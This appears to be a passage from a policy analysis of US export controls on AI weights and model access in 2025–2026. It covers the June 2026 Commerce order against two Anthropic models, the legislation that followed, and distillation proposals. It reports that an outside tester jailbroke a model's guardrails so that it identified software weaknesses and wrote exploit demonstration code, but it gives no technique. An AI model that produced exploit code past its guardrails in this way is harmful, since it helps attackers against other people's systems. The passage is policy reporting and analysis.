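The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In February 2026 BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had planned to rescind portions of the framework and issue a simpler one for deploying American AI abroad.

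Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule, which would have to go to Congress before taking effect. Commerce replied that it had only described how it would use its discretion while it worked on a replacement. GAO disagreed in May 2026, finding that the announcement should have gone to Congress and that Commerce was acting as if it had rescinded the framework, which was still legally in effect. Companies therefore had to choose whether to follow a rule that officials had disowned but that was still law, a decision the law firm Pillsbury describes as depending on the risk. The control on weights was still in effect in June 2026, when Commerce used other means to restrict access to Anthropic's models.

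BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in the rule that also restricted remote access to chips. It presented this part of the rule as formalizing what it had announced 18 months earlier, and did not mention weights in its press release. Officials seem to have dropped the control because it belonged to a framework that the new administration disliked, rather than because they had concluded that weights should move freely.

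### The case for keeping a control on weights

Without 4E091, a private model's weights presumably fall into the residual category, EAR99, unless another entry on the control list applies. An American company could then sell a copy of a frontier model to an ordinary commercial firm in China without a license, unless it had reason to know of a forbidden use or user. Leading developers are unlikely to want to, since the weights are their most valuable property. BIS could stop a particular sale with an is-informed letter if it learned of the sale in time.

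But the developer's interest and the government's may differ. A company short of money might sell its most valuable asset, the weights, or a wealthy foreign government might demand a private copy as a condition of a large contract. BIS argued in 2025 that even one diversion could be disastrous, because a terrorist group that got the weights might have permanent use of the model's full abilities. Under a license requirement, the government reviews such a deal before the weights are exported, while it can still block the transfer. The requirement is also a small burden if such deals are rare, and developers can check in advance whether a published threshold covers their model, which they can't do when the control is imposed by letter.

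That is a reasonable argument for a narrow control, but a much weaker one for the 2025 version, which set a presumption of denial for companies from most of the world and claimed control over models that foreigners had trained in their own countries. A rule that covered only transfers to D:5 countries and to companies based there would have addressed the main danger and given allies little reason to object.

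### What a license rule adds against theft

BIS gave theft as a reason for the control, even though a license requirement does not itself stop thieves. It reasoned that every copy stored abroad is another target, even in an allied country with a trustworthy owner. The rule would have limited the number of targets by restricting who could hold the weights and where, and its security conditions would have made the remaining copies harder to steal. Those conditions were the part of the framework that addressed theft most directly, but nobody ever had to meet them because Commerce stopped enforcing the rule before they took effect.

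Even in full force, the rule's security conditions would have left a large gap, because they applied only to companies that received permission to export weights or to receive large numbers of chips. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and asked for neither would have had no duty under the rule to protect them better, so a foreign intelligence service would have had good reason to target such developers first. If theft is the main worry, a security standard for every company that holds frontier weights, at home or abroad, would do more than a licensing system.

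Licensing does help against people who hold the weights lawfully. An employee or business partner who is allowed to use the file may not clearly be stealing it when they send a copy overseas. Under 4E091, that transfer could still have been an illegal export, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that anyone broke in.

### What it can do once open models catch up

Controlling private weights is useful only while private models are ahead of public ones, so the 2025 rule let the control threshold rise with the best open-weight model. Such a rule can delay a rival's access to a capability but cannot prevent it permanently. If a comparable open model appears six months after a controlled model, the control has delayed rivals by at most six months.

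The value of a six-month delay depends on how the model might be used. In that time a developer can find and fix some of the weaknesses that a new model exposes in other people's software, so an attacker who gets the model later gains less from it. BIS described a similar benefit when it wrote of a staged release, with time to understand each generation and prepare defenses before the weights spread. A delay helps much less against a biological weapon, because the defenses may take years to build. The government could prolong the delay only by restricting open publication as well. BIS declined to do that in 2025, and it could not restrict publication by a foreign developer that trained its model without American technology.

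## What happened when the US restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers for voluntary cooperation. Ten days later, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to help decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Developers could then give the government access to those models up to 30 days before other early users, and work with officials to choose those users.

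That part of the order did not authorize officials to require a license or advance approval for a new model. Another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, so the order left the Commerce Department's power to stop a release unchanged.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the review system existed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong guardrails against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that use it to defend computer systems, through a program called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing by early June.

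### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company summarized it that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government did not release the text, so for the first few days most lawyers worked from Anthropic's description. Reuters had seen a copy by Monday. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

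Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual license before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including any release to a foreign national inside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

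The letter cites two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a rule that allows is-informed letters about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Rozenshtein had therefore guessed the type of letter correctly.

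The military intelligence rule is a poor basis for such a broad order. Fear that Russian military intelligence might use Fable 5 is a good reason to keep the model from Russia, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a translator in Toronto or an Anthropic engineer from Norway. Russian agents might work through accounts in friendly countries, as Commerce could argue, but they might equally work through American accounts, which the order did not cover. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". It also reads the letter as treating use through an API as a release of the model, which contradicts BIS's opinions on cloud software.

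The power to control emerging technologies is not tied to particular countries, but the statute requires interagency review and public notice before the department identifies such a technology. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had taken those steps (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). When asked about the letter at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter does not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a sufficient answer under the rule on military intelligence, but it does not clearly address the statute's procedure for emerging technologies.

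Lutnick named a type of risk but gave no evidence for it. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he did not justify the need for the restrictions. The letter also did not explain how a foreign intelligence service would use the models.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic disabled both models within hours for all its customers, including Americans, while its other models stayed online. It said it did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

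The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking foreign countries. A website can usually estimate a user's location from the network address, but not the user's citizenship. Suppose forty programmers at a software company in Ohio share one account, and two of them are in the country on work visas. To keep serving that company lawfully, Anthropic would have had to know who was typing each request and what citizenship that person held. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which suggests that it had not done so before.

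Licenses would not have helped much either. An individual license suits the sale of a machine to a named buyer, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also had very little time. HSF Kramer reports a 90-minute deadline, which Anthropic's own statements do not mention, but even a few days would hardly have been enough to check so many passports.

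Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made American customers feel the effects of an order aimed at foreigners. Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for a few organizations willing to vouch for their users. But those organizations would still have had to keep their own foreign employees away from the models, and few large companies could arrange that in an evening. When the government restored access for some organizations two weeks later, it exempted their foreign staff as well, which suggests Anthropic was right to think it could not simply filter out foreign users.

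### Anthropic's foreign staff

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but it is hard to say how many it affected. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs at up to 70 percent and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' engineers.

That does not follow, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

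The 70 percent figure is uncertain. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) says that company-level figures are not public. It cites a similar figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That count was not limited to the labs, and it would include an American who had studied in London. The order therefore probably affected well under 70 percent of Anthropic's staff. Even a small group could matter if it included the people who had built the guardrails.

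If the order had lasted, Anthropic could have applied for licenses for these employees. Each application covers one person, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

People at other labs worried too. According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objected, and the idea did not appear in the June 2 order. Ten days later, the letter to Anthropic had that effect there, though perhaps nobody intended it as a policy on foreign staff.

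### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides agree on roughly what set off the order. An outside partner testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way around some of the model's guardrails, and the government learned of it. Anthropic later named the partner as Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable in a way that got it to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

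The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes his June 13 post on X. According to Sacks, the jailbreak got past the guardrails that separated the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the export control after Amodei refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so his account is secondhand.

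Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the weaknesses minor. When it gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the weaknesses that Fable had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration code, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce it. An outside security executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

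These tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker almost nothing new. If a Chinese model can produce the same answers, withholding Fable from China does not keep them from anyone there. But Sacks was worried about what else the same method might unlock, which the tests do not cover. Anthropic replies that the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. It also says it deliberately set the guardrails to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the jailbreak only got requests of this kind through.

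The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument. Anthropic named the models it tested and reported the results, while the government gave no example in the letter of a more dangerous answer. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had more to lose than anyone else. Its account also changed slightly. On June 12 it mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it did not mention the demonstration code until June 30.

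Kessler told the House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its guardrails before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the experts Kessler named thought well of guardrails that the order treated as inadequate. Both views could be right, since strong guardrails can still have a gap. But Anthropic is the source for CAISI's view, and Kessler did not describe any findings that would help settle the question.

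The claim that Anthropic refused to act has some support. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's account that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. However, the timing makes the refusal look less stubborn. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted it on Friday, the day the letter arrived, so Anthropic may have had only hours to assess the report. Anthropic also says it received only verbal evidence. The four House members asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, which suggests that Congress did not know.

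Several other claims come from unnamed sources. One is that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the administration himself. Kessler declined to confirm or deny this. Another is that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Semafor's source said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the letter's emphasis on military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but Anthropic says that officials did not raise this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

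Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge for a dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but that doesn't show that he had a part in Lutnick's decision. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute, and the published legal grounds do not mention it.

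### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei took a less active role. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction.

The first result was a June 26 letter from Lutnick to Brown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. About 200 firms had used Mythos before the order.

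Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained restricted. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. Officials could check a list of organizations for Mythos, whereas members of the public could use Fable, and its safety depended on its safeguards. Oddly, though, for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

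Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on June 30. In a letter quoted in Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that a license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, and that deemed exports no longer required one either. The wording shows that Commerce had claimed control over the models themselves, not particular answers, but it leaves open whether a customer who merely uses a model has received an export.

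Lutnick removed Anthropic's need for a license instead of granting one in either letter, which was probably simpler. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but according to Kessler, an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. Lutnick could impose the license requirement largely on his own authority, and apparently could lift it the same way.

According to Baran, Lutnick based his decision partly on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

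Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their guardrails, so the government can test both before a broad release. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

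Much of this resembles the voluntary system in the June 2 executive order, which disclaimed any mandatory approval. Within a month, however, Anthropic had to do roughly what the order describes to keep its models on the market, and it now faces a penalty if it stops cooperating.

The settlement also included a technical repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, at the price of more false alarms. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four measures:

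- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this might have made the argument in June more precise, but to end it, both sides would have had to accept the same person's scores.

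Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world on July 1, and customers of the large cloud providers got it back soon afterward. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give anyone access, but said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to the rest of its American and international partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos after the formal control ended.

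The models came back without a court ruling. Anthropic never sued over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. It asked a judge to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation. That may be good advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, courts will have few chances to decide whether such orders are lawful.

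### What the government asked of OpenAI

On June 26, the day of the partial approval for Mythos, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 organizations. The company had been showing the model to the government for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

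The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information. Lutnick also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after the company had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials.

OpenAI's legal position was quite different from Anthropic's. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and it described no order or license requirement. By its account, it could lawfully have released the model to everyone. Some accounts blur the difference between a request and an order. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated".

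The arrangement resembled in form the system promised in the June 2 order, with early government access and a jointly chosen group of first users. But the agencies had not finished designing that system, and the order refers to collaboration on choosing partners, not a government veto over each one. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and it released the model more widely in July.

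The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, since officials also held back a rival that had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. It doesn't explain why Anthropic instead got an order with criminal penalties. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic at first did not.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, because the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

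## How would a permanent rule on access to running models work?

As of early December 2026, no general American rule restricts access to AI models through an API, so a foreign customer needs no license merely to send requests to a frontier model on servers in the United States. The June order bound one company and ended within three weeks, and the November rule concerns chips. Narrower restrictions, such as Treasury sanctions and the limits on helping weapons programs, still apply to some customers and uses. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS also warned in 2025 that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries.

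A permanent rule has to specify whom it bars, which models it covers, how much use triggers it and which uses it exempts. Lutnick's letter in June set crude terms that covered all foreign nationals, two named models and any amount of use.

### Whom to bar

Three hypothetical customers use the same American model. A Chinese graduate student in Boston on a student visa uses it to write code for a thesis. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company buys access from a reseller, so the developer knows only the reseller. A French bank uses it to look for weaknesses in the bank's own software.

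| Whom the rule bars | Student in Boston | Singapore subsidiary | French bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign nationals, as in June | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nationals of D:5 countries or Macau | Blocked | Blocked only for staff from those places | Blocked only for staff from those places |
| Users located in those places | Allowed while in Boston | Allowed | Allowed, except at a branch in Hong Kong, for example |
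| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there | Allowed | Blocked, if the seller finds out about the parent | Allowed |
| Everyone not on an approved list | Blocked, unless the list covers the university | Blocked | Blocked, unless the list covers the bank |

A nationality rule aimed at China and the other D:5 countries would cut off the student's access but let a Singaporean engineer at the subsidiary keep working for the Chinese parent. If the rule copied the deemed-export rule, the student could regain access by becoming a permanent resident. The provider would also need to know the citizenship of every user, including each of the bank's employees.

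Location is much easier to check, since a network address shows roughly where a user is. But a location rule would not block the subsidiary, which is probably the customer a government would most want to stop. It would also cut off the student during a summer at home and any American visiting Shanghai.

An ownership rule blocks the subsidiary but not the other two. BIS has used one for advanced chips since October 2023, so exporters already know how it works. Resellers make such a rule harder to apply. It has to require either the developer or the reseller to identify the real customer, and specify who is liable if neither does. It also has to define ownership. A Singapore company in which several Chinese investors together hold 40 percent has no Chinese parent, so a rule that covered only companies with a Chinese parent would miss it.

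A rule that combined ownership and location would sort these customers best. It would not stop the student from passing answers to someone in Beijing. A nationality rule would shut out every Chinese student in the country to prevent that, but an American student could still do it.

### Which models to cover

The 2025 control on weights used training compute to decide which models it covered. Training compute is fairly easy to check but only a rough measure of what a model can do. A list of named models is clearer, but officials have to update it with every release. Without a published standard, they can also add one company's model and leave out a competitor's equally capable one.

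Testing what a model can do addresses the underlying concern most directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer points out that the government lacks a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

Such a standard would have to specify whether officials test a model with or without its guardrails. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test without guardrails would treat them alike. The student and the bank could then lose Fable even though it would refuse their most dangerous requests. A test with guardrails would let them keep Fable, but its legal status could change suddenly if someone found a serious jailbreak.

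For weights, only testing without guardrails makes sense, because anyone who has the file can remove the guardrails. For API access, the developer controls the guardrails and can repair them, so it is more reasonable to test the product with them in place. A rule could give the developer a fixed number of days to fix a jailbreak before any license requirement took effect, which the June order did not do.

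### New abilities only, or every dangerous one?

Officials also have to decide what result justifies controlling a model. Hoefer describes two standards. The narrow one covers a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, while the broad one covers any model with a sensitive ability.

The best argument for the narrow standard is that withholding something widely available achieves little and still hurts American companies and their allies. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model finds software flaws as well as an American one. If the United States cuts off foreigners' access to the American model, the engineer in Shanghai switches to the Chinese model and loses nothing. The French bank may switch too, and then an American company loses a customer to a Chinese developer with no gain in security.

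Defenders of the broad standard answer that waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Comparisons between models can also mislead. If one model completes an attack in nine of ten attempts and another completes it in one of ten, both "can" do it, but an attacker would much prefer the first. And if each release is only slightly better than the last, a test that compares each model with the one before it may never find an improvement large enough to justify controls, even though the models become far more dangerous over several years.

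Much depends on how the standard defines "available elsewhere." In June, Anthropic defended Fable by comparing it with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a weak argument against restricting Fable, because the government could restrict GPT-5.5 as well. If each American model counted as a reason not to control the others, officials could never control any of them. The comparison with Kimi is much stronger, since Washington can't withdraw a Chinese model. A narrow standard should therefore compare an American model with what foreigners could still use if the government restricted every similar American model.

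Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity for such comparisons, which require up-to-date knowledge of models around the world. This is a serious problem, but the government might still be able to keep the narrow standard if it used the broad one only to justify a short hold on a new model. The hold would lapse unless officials showed within a set time that the model added something to what was already available. Regulators can write a comparison that changes as models improve into law, as they did in the 2025 weights rule, which exempted private models no better than the best open one.

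### How much use, and what for

A threshold based on the amount of use would exempt small customers from the rule. This makes sense for rented chips, because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, but less sense for access to a finished model, because an attacker may need only a few good answers.

Volume matters more for distillation, but it is still an unreliable sign. Suppose the French bank's 20,000 employees each send 50 requests a day for ordinary work, or a million in total. A company that wants a million answers a day to train a rival model can spread its requests over 10,000 accounts, so that each sends 100 a day, as a busy programmer might. A fixed threshold would flag the bank but miss the distiller. A provider could learn more from the pattern of use across accounts, but only if it can see the requests.

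Exemptions by purpose have a similar problem. Most people would want to exempt defensive security work, but it involves the same requests as looking for flaws in someone else's software. The developer can see the code but not who owns the system that runs it. An exemption for defenders therefore depends on knowing who the customer is, and the French bank would probably have to prove its identity and explain its plans to qualify.

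### The Remote Access Security Act

The closest thing to a general rule before Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler of New York. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over the internet or another network, to an item that is physically somewhere else. BIS could regulate this access as it regulates exports, but only after the commerce secretary determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie reads the bill as covering both rented computing power and software sold as an online service, though the required determination may exclude some such services.

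If the bill became law, BIS would no longer need to argue that an answer sent from Virginia to Shanghai is an export of the model. But the bill leaves almost all the design choices to the agency. It does not tie "foreign person" to any country, so both the Singapore subsidiary and the French bank would qualify. On its face, the definition also includes the student, because it requires only that the user be in a different place from the item, and the student is in Boston while the model is in Virginia. In the House debate, Representative Baumgartner described the bill as limited to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text contains no such list.

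Most of the speakers worried about Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The bill has no threshold for models, no minimum amount of use, no exempt purposes and no requirement to check customers' identities. The "serious risk" test also does not require the secretary to consider whether other models can do the same thing, so it would permit the broad standard.

The bill is more specific about fault, covering access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" while leaving the existing standard for criminal cases unchanged. A developer that never asked who was behind a reseller might therefore break a future BIS rule through carelessness. One that made reasonable checks but was deceived by a forged document might not, which would be milder than the strict civil liability that applies to exports. The wording is awkward, though, because it attaches the fault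 to the access, while the provider is usually the one able to check.

BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any regulations it planned under the new power, including the risk each rule was meant to address, how it would do so and how it would affect the economy. The committees could not veto a rule. The duty to inform them applies to regulations, so BIS might be able to send another is-informed letter to a single company without telling them. Rozenshtein wrote in June that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". The bill would provide the legal power, but very few standards and very little process.

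The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee, according to CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. That committee already had a companion bill, which Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie did not expect the Senate to spend floor time on the House bill, but thought senators might pass it by unanimous consent.

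Supporters have also tried to attach it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes an earlier attempt in the Senate by McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden. Lawler offered the text again as an amendment to the House's defense bill for 2027, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In June 2026 a coalition organized by FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, asked congressional leaders to include it.

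Three chip bills, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, have had more success. By July, they were the priority of lawmakers who wanted to keep AI chips from China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Banks's office. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the three as the export measures in the House's bill. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. They limit exports of chips and of the machines that make them, but would not require a license to use a model through an API. Even if Congress added the Remote Access Security Act, the French bank would not need permission unless BIS imposed a license requirement.

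### Proposals against distillation

A separate group of proposals addresses distillation. These proposals target what customers do with a model's answers, so in principle most foreign customers could continue using the models as before.

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced in a memorandum that the government had information about distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly based in China, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports. The office promised to share information with developers, work out good defenses and explore ways to hold the attackers accountable. It also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of a company's own model. IAPS, a policy institute that favors stronger action, objects in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the memorandum does not specify penalties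 or the legal powers behind them.

A House bill, introduced eight days before the memorandum, would supply some. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would penalize "model extraction attacks" on American models whose weights are private. As introduced, it defines an attack as the unauthorized extraction of a model's abilities to build or improve another model, by any of three routes:

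- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- using false or unauthorized credentials
- breaking terms of service that specifically forbid using the answers to train another model

Investigators could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, coordination among accounts, a focus on particular abilities, or a match with another model's development schedule. This uses volume better than a fixed threshold would, because the French bank's million daily requests would be only one piece of evidence.

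The government would first identify the attackers and publish their names. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add those responsible for later attacks to BIS's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the organizations on it. Being listed would make it harder for a company to buy chips, but if using a model remotely is not an export, it would not by itself stop the company from using an American model. The president could also freeze attackers' property under sanctions law, which would make it very hard for an American developer to sell them anything, including API access.

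The bill mainly targets foreign companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or Russia, and others under the direction of such companies. The Singapore subsidiary fits that description, but it would face penalties only if officials found that it had carried out an attack or supplied accounts for one. Its reseller might also face penalties if it is a foreign company that knowingly sells accounts to customers whom the developer's terms exclude. However, that provision mentions only exclusions based on location, so it might not cover a reseller that helped the subsidiary get around a ban based on ownership.

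The definition also includes any other foreign person who attempts an attack. Suppose the French bank used a model's answers to train a small program that sorts customers' emails, and the developer's terms forbade this. On a literal reading, the bank would have carried out a model extraction attack and could end up on a public list of attackers. An American bank that did the same could not be listed, because the bill covers only foreigners. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but criticizes this reliance on terms of service. The criticism seems right, because a developer writes its own terms and can change them, so a private company would partly decide which foreigners the government may punish. Congress could fix this by limiting the penalties to large-scale or fraudulent extraction.

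The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a meeting on April 22, according to IAPS, and gave the leading role to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department, as in the original text. The coalition letter from FDD Action asked for this bill to be included in the defense bill as well. This bill had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

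Federal agencies had meanwhile issued warnings but no general rule. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency called the distillation campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. A bipartisan bill introduced in October would have the government's standards institute write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November a joint House report again recommended penalizing "illicit extraction" (House Homeland Security Committee et al., 2026).

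### What developers have asked for

Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of control in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. He wrote that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

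This would apply to the model rather than to particular customers, so it would not be an export control. If the government blocked a model, the student, the subsidiary, the bank and every American would lose access to it. Nobody would need to check customers' passports or trace companies' owners. Blocking a model makes sense when it is too dangerous for the general public, since American criminals could misuse it too, but it makes less sense when the fear is that one foreign army will use a model that is otherwise safe to sell.

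Anthropic has also supported export controls. In July it called for tighter ones and argued that Chinese competitors were quickly catching up through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). It may well be right about the security risk, but it also has a commercial interest in rules that make its products harder to copy. OpenAI's main public position on access is narrower. It says the process it went through with GPT-5.6 in June should not become the long-term default.

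### Licensing by the provider

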